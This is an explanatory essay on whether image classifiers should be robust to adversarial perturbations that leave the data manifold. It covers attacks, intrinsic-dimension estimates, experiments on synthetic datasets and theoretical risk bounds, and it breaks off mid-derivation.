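# Whether deep networks should be robust to perturbations that leave the data manifold

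## Adversarial perturbations and the data manifold

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on these perturbations concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a classifier can do well on ordinary photographs yet fail on nearly all of them once an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judged that networks were still far less robust than human vision.

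Many adversarial perturbations move a picture in directions in which real pictures never vary. Within the space of all possible pixel grids, photographs occupy a thin, low-dimensional region called the data manifold, and a classifier learns only from examples on or near it. Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should be expected to give correct answers just off the manifold.

### Attacks, norm balls and robust accuracy

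An image with D pixel values is a point x in a D-dimensional space, and D is its ambient dimension. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D = 3,072. Write f(x) for the class to which the network gives the highest probability and y for the correct class. A perturbation δ is adversarial if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

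where ε limits the size of the change and p picks the measure of distance. Two measures dominate:

- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_D²), is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δ_D|), is the largest change to any single value.

The inputs within ε of x form a norm ball. Under L2 the ball is round, and an attacker can put the whole change into one pixel or spread it thinly over thousands. Under L∞ it is a cube, and every value can change by up to ε at once. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the L2 distance from the centre of that cube to a corner is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

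Robust accuracy is the share of N test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball:

robust accuracy = (1/N) × #{n : f(xₙ + δ) = yₙ for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

Evaluators cannot search the whole ball of allowed perturbations in 3,072 dimensions, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their experiments had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy.

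The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent. It looks for the perturbation in the ball that most increases the network's training loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Each step moves the perturbation uphill and then pulls it back into the ball:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y))).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction of steepest increase, α is the step size, and for L∞ the projection Π clips each component of δ to [−ε, ε]. A second clip keeps the pixel values within the valid range. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran a version of this attack for 40 steps from each of five random starting points per image, because a single run can get stuck.

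Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. In place of the loss on clean images, the training procedure minimises the worst loss that the attack can find nearby:

min over w of Σₙ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xₙ + δ; w), yₙ) ],

where w stands for the network's weights. It is expensive, since every weight update needs a fresh attack on every image in the batch. Stutz and colleagues followed a common compromise and trained on half clean and half perturbed images.

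None of these definitions involves the data manifold. The ball extends equally far in directions in which images naturally vary and directions in which they never do.

### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold of dimension d is a set that resembles flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near manifolds whose dimension is far below D.

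Two observations support the manifold hypothesis for images, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats both. Slightly changing the contrast or brightness of any photograph gives another photograph, and random pixel values practically never form a picture. The dSprites collection provides an exact, artificial example. It contains 64 by 64 greyscale images, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart, and *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) adapted it for geometric measurements. Four numbers fix each image within a class: size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The hearts therefore form a four-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the squares and ellipses form two more. Theorists usually model real data the same way, with a separate manifold for each class.

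*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) treats the low dimension of image data as an empirical premise and says that real images concentrate near a manifold rather than exactly on one. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) objects to the term "manifold" because being low-dimensional and being a manifold are unrelated properties. Three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional, but the junction keeps them from forming a manifold. A 999,999-dimensional sphere is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. Arguments about adversarial perturbations mostly rely on the data being low-dimensional. They need the smoothness of a true manifold only to specify exactly which directions lead off it.

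### How low is the dimension?

The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent ways the data vary locally, and D − d is the dimension gap, or codimension. For real datasets, d is unknown but can be estimated in several ways.

The most common relies on nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d, so the spacing of successive neighbours reveals d. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate at x is

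d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σⱼ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

Pope and colleagues averaged such estimates over whole datasets. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) did the same and added local principal component analysis (local PCA), which fits a flat patch to each neighbourhood and counts the directions in which the points spread appreciably. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) combined neighbour distances with the angles between neighbours.

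Newer estimates use diffusion models, generative networks that learn to remove noise from images. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that when the noise is very small, the model's correction points directly back to the manifold. The corrections around an image therefore span the directions that lead off the manifold, and subtracting the number of these directions from D gives d. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, devised a faster diffusion-based method, and *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives another diffusion-based estimate for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

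| Dataset | Values per image | Method | Estimated d | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | Nearest neighbours | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST | 784 | Local PCA | 38 | Haldar and colleagues |
| MNIST | 784 | Diffusion model | 66–152, depending on the digit | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| MNIST | 784 | Diffusion model | about 130 on average | Kamkari and colleagues |
| MNIST | 784 | Diffusion model | 97 | *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* |
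| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Nearest neighbours | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Nearest neighbours | 28–32 | Haldar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Local PCA | 9 | Haldar and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, birds and cats | 3,072 | Distances, with and without angles | 16–34 | Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | Nearest neighbours | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |

Estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension usually fall between about 10 and 30, but the MNIST results suggest that such figures are unreliable. Even for the digit "1" alone, the eight estimators in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) give values from about 8 to 85.

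Part of the disagreement comes from bias in the estimators. On synthetic data, both *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) and *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that common nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the dimension, and that the error grows with the true dimension. When Stanczuk and colleagues built artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, the maximum-likelihood estimator gave values of 34 to 40. An ImageNet estimate of 43 could therefore correspond to a true dimension above 100.

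Bias of that size does not obviously explain all of the gap between the MNIST estimates, though. On artificial images with 20 degrees of freedom, the same estimator returned 14 to 16, slightly more than the 13 to 14 it returned on MNIST, which would put MNIST nearer 20 than 130. The rest of the gap probably comes from scale. Diffusion-based methods work at very low noise levels, where faint pixel-level variation counts as much as the slant of a digit. Shrinking the MNIST images from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 cut the estimate in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* from 97 to 30, although the digits stayed the same. Ong and colleagues call the dimension of noisy data partly ill-defined, since noise in every pixel strictly gives the data the full ambient dimension.

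Attempts to settle the matter with autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and rebuild it, also give conflicting results. Stanczuk and colleagues found that the rebuilding error on MNIST was still falling steeply at the layer widths that nearest-neighbour estimates suggest. Ong and colleagues trained a smaller autoencoder on one digit at a time, with widths from 13 to 31, and found no improvement in that range from widths above their own estimates.

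Much of this uncertainty does not matter for the dispute about robustness. The highest diffusion-based estimate for MNIST still leaves 632 of 784 dimensions outside the manifold, and an intrinsic dimension of 30 for CIFAR-10 leaves 3,042 of 3,072. These rough estimates are enough for an argument that relies only on a large dimension gap, but not for one that depends on which directions lie off the manifold at a given photograph.

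### Splitting a perturbation in two

At any point x on a smooth manifold, the directions that run along it form the tangent space, with d dimensions, and the directions at right angles to it form the normal space, with D − d. Let M be a D × d matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the tangent space. Then P = MMᵀ projects any vector onto the tangent space, and every perturbation splits as

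δ = Pδ + (I − P)δ,

where I is the identity matrix. The tangent part Pδ is the on-manifold part of the change and the normal part (I − P)δ is the off-manifold part. Because they are perpendicular, their squared L2 lengths add up to that of δ.

Suppose all the data in a plane lie on the horizontal axis, with class A to the left of zero and class B to the right. Then P keeps the horizontal coordinate and sets the vertical one to zero. For δ = (0.1, 0.2), the tangent part is (0.1, 0) and the normal part is (0, 0.2). Their squared lengths are 0.01 and 0.04, so the normal part, which points off the manifold, accounts for 80% of the squared length of δ.

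Suppose one classifier predicts B when x₁ > 0 and another predicts B when x₁ + 2x₂ > 0. The data lie on the axis where x₂ = 0, so the two classifiers agree on every data point and ordinary test data cannot distinguish them. Adding δ = (0.1, 0.2) to the class-A point (−0.3, 0) gives (−0.2, 0.2). The first classifier computes −0.2 and still predicts A, but the second computes −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 and switches to B. The normal part of δ alone would also have switched the second classifier to B (−0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1), but the tangent part alone would not (−0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2). The shortest L2 perturbation from (−0.3, 0) to the decision boundary has length 0.3 for the first classifier and about 0.13 for the second.

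When the input dimension D is much larger than the manifold dimension d, a perturbation in a random direction is mostly normal to the manifold. The expected share of its squared length in the tangent space is d/D, which is just under 1% for CIFAR-10 with d = 30. Attackers do not choose directions at random, so this result alone does not describe real attacks.

On a curved manifold the split is only approximate, because a straight step along the tangent space leaves the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of length 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. In general, the error depends on the reach τ, the largest distance within which every point off the manifold has a single nearest point on it. Koulakis and Seibold's formula for τ implies that if two points on the manifold are a distance s apart, each lies within s²/(2τ) of the tangent space at the other. The split therefore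 works well for steps much shorter than the reach, but for real photographs nobody knows the reach or the manifold exactly.

An on-manifold change can also change an image's correct label. A slightly thicker pen stroke leaves a handwritten 5 a 5, but a larger change along the manifold of digits can turn it into a 6, and a network that then classifies it as a 6 is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an on-manifold perturbation as adversarial only if the original label remains the most probable under the true distribution of the data.

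### Two meanings of "off-manifold"

Researchers use "off-manifold" for two situations that have little in common for a human observer.

One kind of off-manifold input is a natural image plus a tiny step normal to the data manifold. A photograph of a dog with each pixel value shifted by at most 8/255 is, strictly, no longer a natural image, but people still immediately label it "dog", so there is a correct answer and the network gets it wrong.

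In the other, the input is far from all natural data. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient ascent until a CIFAR-10 network gave one class, such as cat, a probability above 90%. The resulting images still look like noise to a person. The network has to pick one of its ten classes, so its mistake is being so confident. The team also measured the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry substantial variance in a set of samples. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the generated images of a class, and roughly 10 for natural images of the same class.

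The farthest corner of the 8/255 cube is 1.74 from the original image in L2, whereas an image of uniform random noise lies around 16 or more from any given image, because each of its 3,072 values contributes at least 1/12 to the expected squared distance. Robust accuracy tests only perturbations inside the cube, so a network could score perfectly on it and still classify noise with very high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues argue that vulnerability to small perturbations and confidence on noise share a cause, since a "cat" region that spreads through almost the whole space will pass close to every photograph of a dog. But this is a hypothesis about networks, and evidence of one failure is not by itself evidence of the other.

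### The question in dispute

The disagreement is mainly about whether deep networks should be robust to small perturbations off the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe the usual requirement geometrically. A robust classifier must be correct everywhere in the ε-tube, the set of all points within ε of the manifold. However low the dimension of the manifold, the tube has the full dimension D of the input space, just as a thin wire has volume although the curve along its centre has none. The requirement therefore extends to points off the manifold, which the training data do not cover.

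There are three main answers:

- **The artefact view:** errors off the manifold are a harmless by-product of fitting low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier that is right on the manifold has done its job.
- **The full-robustness view:** people label slightly perturbed images without trouble, so a classifier that fails on them has learned the wrong concept and is open to a real threat.
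- **The threat-model view:** the target should come from what actual attackers want, know and can change, for which a small norm ball is a poor stand-in whether or not its points lie on the manifold.

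## The case that off-manifold errors are an artefact

On the artefact view, networks fail off the data manifold because they lack training data there, and these failures are harmless. The research behind this view mostly supports the first claim, with much less support for the second. The researchers who ran the main experiments do not claim that the failures are harmless.

### The extrapolation argument

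The loss that a network minimises depends only on its outputs at the training images. If all natural images lie exactly on the manifold, then adding any function h that is zero on the manifold to a classifier's score f changes neither its training loss nor its error on any natural test set. Off the manifold h can be anything, so the classifiers f and f + h can disagree at every point there. The earlier pair in the plane, x₁ > 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, is an example with h = 2x₂.

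A network extrapolates when it is given an input off the data manifold. Haldar and colleagues distinguish the oracle boundary, by which a person would label any possible image, from the estimated boundary that a network learns. With enough data, the two roughly agree on the manifold. Off the manifold, the estimated boundary is "merely an extrapolation", and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the oracle boundary.

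*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how this happens in piecewise-linear networks, which divide the input space into regions and apply one linear formula in each. The training data determine where the boundaries between regions lie. No data lie further out to create more boundaries, so the outermost regions extend forever and the network applies the same formula throughout each one. This account best fits inputs far from all data, but the network's slope off the manifold is also unconstrained close to the data, because no training images lie just above or below the manifold to fix it.

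The claim that the failures are unimportant begins with probability. A classifier's expected error is an average over the data distribution p:

expected error = P(f(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from p.

If p puts all its probability on the manifold, no change to f elsewhere can alter this number. Statistical learning theory generally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that error rates on adversarial inputs are so high that these inputs clearly come from a different distribution. On this view, a robustness test off the manifold measures performance on a task the network was never given.

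A digit classifier that misreads a 5 because the pen stroke is slightly thicker has not learned what a 5 looks like. If it misreads a 5 because someone has changed background pixels that were black in every training image, it may still have learned everything about 5s that can be learned from the training data. So a researcher who wants to know how well a network has learned its task should count on-manifold errors and ignore off-manifold ones.

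The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the same idea, noting that "some might ask" whether a classifier is good enough if it works on the images one would naturally encounter. The essay argues that it isn't, partly because many applications have to handle inputs from people they cannot trust, and an attacker does not draw inputs from p. Haldar and colleagues treat off-manifold vulnerability as a natural consequence of the dimension gap, but in the same paper they call it "a pressing issue".

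Experiments can test two parts of the argument, namely whether attacks leave the manifold and whether on-manifold errors track how much a network has learned. Both tests are much cleaner on a dataset whose manifold is fully known, so researchers have built such datasets.

### Letters on a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues called their dataset FONTS. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, rescaled and rotated them, which gave 1.12 million greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine all 784 pixel values: two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for scale and rotation. The decoder, which turns these numbers into an image, is differentiable, so an attack can compute gradients with respect to the six numbers.

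The team attacked its classifiers in two ways. The pixel attack could change every value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The latent attack left the pixels alone and changed the numbers z that generate the image:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y),

where dec is the decoder, ζ the change to z, and η = 0.3 its limit. The letter stays fixed throughout, so whatever this attack produces is another rendering of the same letter and the original label remains correct.

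Stutz and colleagues found that pixel attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. For each attacked image x + δ, they searched for the closest image that the decoder could produce with the letter and font held fixed, and they almost always got back the original image. The distance from the attacked image to the manifold was therefore about ‖δ‖₂, the full length of the perturbation, as it would be for a step perpendicular to the manifold.

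They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the network has learned its task so well that the loss is flat and close to zero on the manifold near x. Moving along the manifold in a tangent direction v then leaves the loss unchanged, so ⟨∇L, v⟩ = 0. Since this holds for every tangent direction, the gradient has no tangent component, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold at a right angle.

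The measured right angle is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Only six of the 784 dimensions lie along the manifold, so a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to it, with less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. The experiment does rule out that pixel attacks work mainly by tilting or shifting the letter, but it does not show that they favour off-manifold directions more than chance would. The same caution applies to the team's result on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters whose manifold is unknown. The team approximated the manifold around each image by the span of its 50 nearest neighbours and again found that attacks left it almost perpendicularly, but a random direction would have only about 6% of its squared length in such a span.

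Latent attacks also succeeded, but the team found successful ones significantly harder to obtain. These attacks changed images in ways that made visual sense, such as rotating or shearing a letter in FONTS. On EMNIST, where a generative network stood in for the unknown decoder, one attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8.

More importantly, Stutz and colleagues found that latent attacks succeeded less often as test error fell, while the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed. They trained classifiers on anywhere from 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks at each size, and test error fell as the training sets grew. For simple fully connected networks, the success rate of pixel attacks stayed near 100% whatever the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is just a possible data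 point that the network gets wrong. The relationship between test error and latent attack success was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but looser on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where the generative network's images were not close enough to real generalisation errors.

Training against latent attacks also improved accuracy on ordinary FONTS images, especially when the training set was small. It did little to improve robustness to pixel attacks.

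This is good evidence for one part of the artefact view. Latent attacks, unlike pixel attacks, show how well these networks learned to classify letters. But if the two kinds of robustness are independent, a network with low test error may still fail under a pixel attack. The experiment cannot settle whether that is a problem, because it depends on what the network is used for.

Stutz and colleagues described adversarial attacks as severe security threats. They disputed other researchers' recent claim that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, and concluded that a network can have both if it gets enough training data.

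### What robustness costs in data

On FONTS, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to match its accuracy on clean images. Stutz and colleagues attribute the need for extra data to the tendency of attacks to leave the manifold, so the network has to learn to handle patterns that look like random noise as well as learn the letters.

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) defines the sample complexity gap as how many more examples a model needs to reach a given level of robust performance than to reach the same level of ordinary performance. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, in a simple model of the data, this gap can be large regardless of the training algorithm or type of model. The same year, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*,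 guessed that classifying all perturbations of natural images correctly takes a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

Robustness takes much more training data for photographs than for letters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network that reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. It was trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats, most of them synthetic. The original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also found that each doubling of the dataset helped less than the one before, although randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, still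 scaled well.

Someone who holds the artefact view may be partly right to call this extra data a waste, since it secures correct answers where natural images never occur. But the theory does not tie the need for more data to the manifold. Schmidt and colleagues' proof draws each class from a Gaussian distribution, which spreads over the entire input space. Their model therefore has no off-manifold region, yet robust learning still needs more data. Adversarial training may need some of its extra data because it requires a margin around every example, on or off the manifold.

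### Squiggles and excusable errors

Kindermans and Staats used their Squiggles dataset to study what happens when data are nearly unlimited. The classifier has to decide whether the curve in each image crosses itself. A program computes 100 points along the curve from a latent code, draws them as a 60-by-60-pixel greyscale image, and works out the correct label from the points. Since 100 points have 200 coordinates, the manifold has at most 200 dimensions, so at least 3,400 of the 3,600 input dimensions lie off it.

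In Squiggles, unlike in FONTS, both classes lie on one connected manifold, because a curve that crosses itself can change smoothly into one that does not. The true boundary between the classes runs through this manifold, so Kindermans and Staats could estimate how difficult an image is by searching for the smallest change to its latent code that alters the correct label. That change is tiny for a curve that barely crosses itself and large for a curve with one big loop.

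They trained a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on 66 million images without repeating any, about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set. The task required a lot of data. Training on 32,758 images gave an accuracy of 89.35%, and training on about 2 million gave 97.95%. The table shows how attacks affected the fully trained network and a version trained on images with Gaussian noise (small, independent random changes to every pixel). Pixel attacks have a maximum L2 length.

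| Image size | Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | Pixels, up to 0.15 | 12.86% |
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | Latent, most effective size | 94.8% |
| 60 × 60 | With Gaussian noise | Pixels, up to 0.15 | 92.84% |
| 120 × 120 | Ordinary | None | 99.59% |
| 120 × 120 | Ordinary | Latent, most effective size | 98.62% |
| 120 × 120 | With Gaussian noise | Pixels, up to 0.15 | 96.50% |
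| 120 × 120 | With Gaussian noise | Pixels, up to 0.30 | 88.52% |

On the smaller images, a pixel attack that is very hard to see lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 86 percentage points, while the worst latent attack lowered it by about 4. Larger latent attacks did less damage. The program recomputes the correct label after each attack, and a big change to the latent code often turns the image into an easy example of one class or the other.

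About 6% of ordinary test images lie within the smallest distance from the true boundary that Kindermans and Staats measured, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. Many of these mistakes are "excusable" because a person would also find the crossing hard to spot. Errors under latent attack also tend to lie closer to the boundary than typical images. Pixel attacks on the ordinary network work on almost any image, and they cause inexcusable errors even on curves with a huge and obvious loop.

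The paper's title could therefore mislead a supporter of the artefact view. Kindermans and Staats excuse errors on difficult images, but not a network's failure on an easy image just because the attack moved it off the manifold.

### The noise remedy

Kindermans and Staats describe training with Gaussian noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon. Their noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, so its typical L2 length is 0.08 × √3,600 = 4.8, or 32 times the length of the pixel attack. The attacked images then fall well within the region that training covers. The error rate under attack dropped from 87.14% to 7.16%, and they conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis explains 92% of the successful attacks. The remaining errors clustered near the true boundary, much like ordinary test errors.

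Most of the network's failures off the manifold went away when it was trained on examples from there, which strongly supports the claim that a lack of such examples caused them.

The remedy, training with Gaussian noise, is a problem for the claim that the failures are harmless, because it trains the network off the original manifold. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so at least 3,400/3,600, or 94%, of its expected squared length points off the manifold of clean curves. Noisy images count as on-manifold only if one redraws the manifold to include them. Kindermans and Staats also had to choose the right answer for a noisy curve, and they kept the clean curve's label, as a person surely would. But keeping that label means accepting that there are right answers off the manifold and that a network can learn them.

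Attacks on the noise-trained network now concentrated on meaningful places in the image, but most of their power still came from the part that lay off the original manifold.

The results at higher resolution are weaker. Doubling the height and width of the images quadruples the number of pixels, so an attack with the same strength per pixel has twice the L2 length, 0.30 instead of 0.15. At that strength the noise-trained network got 88.52% right, compared with 92.84% on the smaller images. The ordinary network became both more accurate and more vulnerable to pixel attacks at the higher resolution. Kindermans and Staats point out that the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so filling it with training examples can take even more data. They do not expect the remedy to scale indefinitely, and say it worked much less well in earlier tests on natural photographs.

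Their own conclusion is that a very large amount of accurately labelled data makes it possible to build a classifier that makes no inexcusable mistakes under small perturbations. They treat that as a goal worth reaching, which would make little sense if off-manifold errors did not matter.

### A bound on off-manifold risk

A recent theorem seems to offer the artefact view something stronger, a proof that off-manifold failures contribute almost nothing to total risk. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, study datasets in which some classes have up to 100 times fewer images than others. They argue that ordinary adversarial training wastes effort on the rare classes, because its attacks drift into regions that the data do not support. Their method, MCAT, penalises the drift. In place of the usual search for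 the highest loss, it solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · d(x + δ) ],

where d measures how far the perturbed image lies from the manifold of its class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MCAT measures this distance in the network's internal features, not in pixels. A second part of the method spreads the classes more evenly in the space of features.

The theorem concerns the robust risk, the average over natural images of the worst loss in the norm ball. The proof splits it into an on-manifold part, where the worst perturbed image stays near the manifold, and an off-manifold part, where it drifts far away. It then bounds the off-manifold part by

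R_off ≤ ρ · ℓ_max,

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss and ρ is a number much smaller than 1. The whole robust risk then exceeds the MCAT objective by at most a term that shrinks like 1/λ.

The small ρ comes from assuming that regions far from the manifold carry negligible probability. This is reasonable for natural images, but it doesn't imply that R_off is small. The robust risk averages over natural images after the attacker has moved each one to the worst point within reach. R_off is therefore small only if the worst perturbation leaves the manifold for very few natural images.

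The two classifiers in the plane show how far apart these conditions can be. Suppose class A occupies the horizontal axis from −0.4 to −0.3 and class B occupies it from 0.3 to 0.4. The classifier predicts B when x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, and the attacker can perturb points by an L2 distance of up to 0.2. Natural data lie off the axis with probability zero, so the bound with ρ = 0 puts the off-manifold risk at zero. But every data point is within 0.4/√5 ≈ 0.18 of the decision boundary, so the attacker can flip all of them. This requires leaving the axis, because flipping a point along it takes a step of at least 0.3. The true off-manifold risk, measured as the share of points that the attacker can flip, is therefore 100%.

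The proof also adds the penalty λ·d to the loss, whereas MCAT subtracts it during training. With MCAT's sign, the same step in the proof leaves a remainder that grows with λ instead of shrinking.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, split the risk without assuming that off-manifold regions are negligible. For a smooth manifold and a small enough ε, they proved that

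R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + NNR(ε).

R_adv is the share of natural inputs that some perturbation of length up to ε can push into error. R_std is the ordinary error rate, R_nor is the share of inputs that fail under a perturbation perpendicular to the manifold, and R_in is the share that fail under a perturbation along it. NNR, the nearby-normal risk, covers inputs that are safe in all these ways but have a close neighbour on the manifold that fails under a perpendicular perturbation. An attacker can reach the point where the neighbour fails by moving the input diagonally, partly along the manifold and partly away from it.

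The NNR term can make up the whole adversarial risk, so off-manifold weaknesses that affect a negligible share of the data can expose all of it. Zhang and colleagues construct a series of classifiers for data on a line segment in the plane. Each classifier's decision boundary comes close to the segment only above and below a set of very narrow intervals. Along the series, the intervals become more numerous while their total length shrinks towards zero. Perturbations perpendicular to the segment then cause errors at almost no data points, and perturbations along it cause none. But once the intervals are dense enough, a diagonal perturbation from any point can cross the boundary near one of them, and the adversarial risk is 100%.

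They also proved that if R_nor is zero, the NNR term disappears and only the ordinary error and the on-manifold risk remain. They therefore suggest that one might improve robustness by working on the perpendicular, off-manifold risk alone, which is nearly the opposite of what the artefact view advises.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) uses the same accounting in its definitions. Its "escape set" contains the natural inputs from which an allowed perturbation of a given size can reach the decision boundary. These inputs lie on the manifold and are weighted by their probability, but the perturbations can leave it.

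Xian and colleagues do not use their theorem to dismiss off-manifold attacks either. They evaluate MCAT with AutoAttack over the full norm ball, so off-manifold points count in every score. One test used a version of CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The full method reached 34.6% robust accuracy, against 24.6% for standard adversarial training. Adding only the manifold penalty raised a baseline from 25.9% to 27.6%. This modest gain is evidence that keeping training attacks near the manifold can help a network withstand attacks that leave it.

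## The case that a classifier should be right off the manifold too

Researchers who want a network to be right throughout the norm ball give three reasons. First, an attacker can pick an input that would never occur naturally. Second, people label slightly perturbed images without trouble, so these images have correct labels. Third, a network that mislabels them must have learned something other than the human concept. The first reason matters only where somebody wants the network to fail, but the other two apply to any network.

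### An attacker does not draw inputs at random

Adversarial risk averages over natural images, but it does not depend on how probable the perturbed images are. An error on an image that never occurs in nature counts in full if an attacker can produce that image by perturbing a typical photograph.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines the boundary susceptibility probability, the chance that a natural input X has a point within a distance r that the classifier labels differently:

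B_r(f) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(X) for some x′ within r of X).

It then shows that a classifier's excess adversarial risk, the amount above the lowest ordinary error that any classifier could reach, is its ordinary excess error plus B_r(f), up to constant factors. If a classifier already does well on natural images, nearly all the remaining risk therefore comes from images close to a decision boundary, whether the nearest part of the boundary crosses the manifold or runs alongside it.

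Xian and colleagues' bound on off-manifold risk assumes that off-manifold regions carry negligible probability, but an attacker may still be able to find errors in those regions. Suppose that only one in a billion of the perturbations in the ball fools a network. Random noise would almost never cause an error, but a gradient attack can often find a bad perturbation within a few hundred steps, because the gradient leads towards it.

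This settles the question of probability only for systems that have an attacker. Two sources give reasons to care about adversarial examples even when the particular attack is unrealistic. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* discusses a well-known demonstration in which a tiny perturbation makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole. The speaker says this "is not a real threat", but values the example because it shows how easily someone can make a model perform arbitrarily badly in settings that do matter. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives less weight to untrusted inputs than to what adversarial examples imply about how poorly people understand the systems they build.

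### Is there a correct answer off the manifold?

Most advocates of full robustness think the correct label for a slightly perturbed image is the one people give it. But someone who holds the artefact view can answer that the data don't contain this label and that no learner could be expected to infer it.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, put the difficulty exactly. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best classifier that anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the data arise. If all classes are equally common, it computes

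p(y | x) = p(x | y) / Σⱼ p(x | j).

Off the manifold, every class has probability zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Even complete knowledge of natural images leaves the answer undefined there.

Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a little noise to the distribution of clean images, so that it covers the whole input space and the formula has a value everywhere. This is a small change, since real photographs already contain some noise.

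The effect is easy to work out for the earlier example in the plane, where all data lie on the horizontal axis, class A to the left of zero and class B to the right. Add a little Gaussian noise of the same strength in both directions. The density of class y at the point (x₁, x₂) is now

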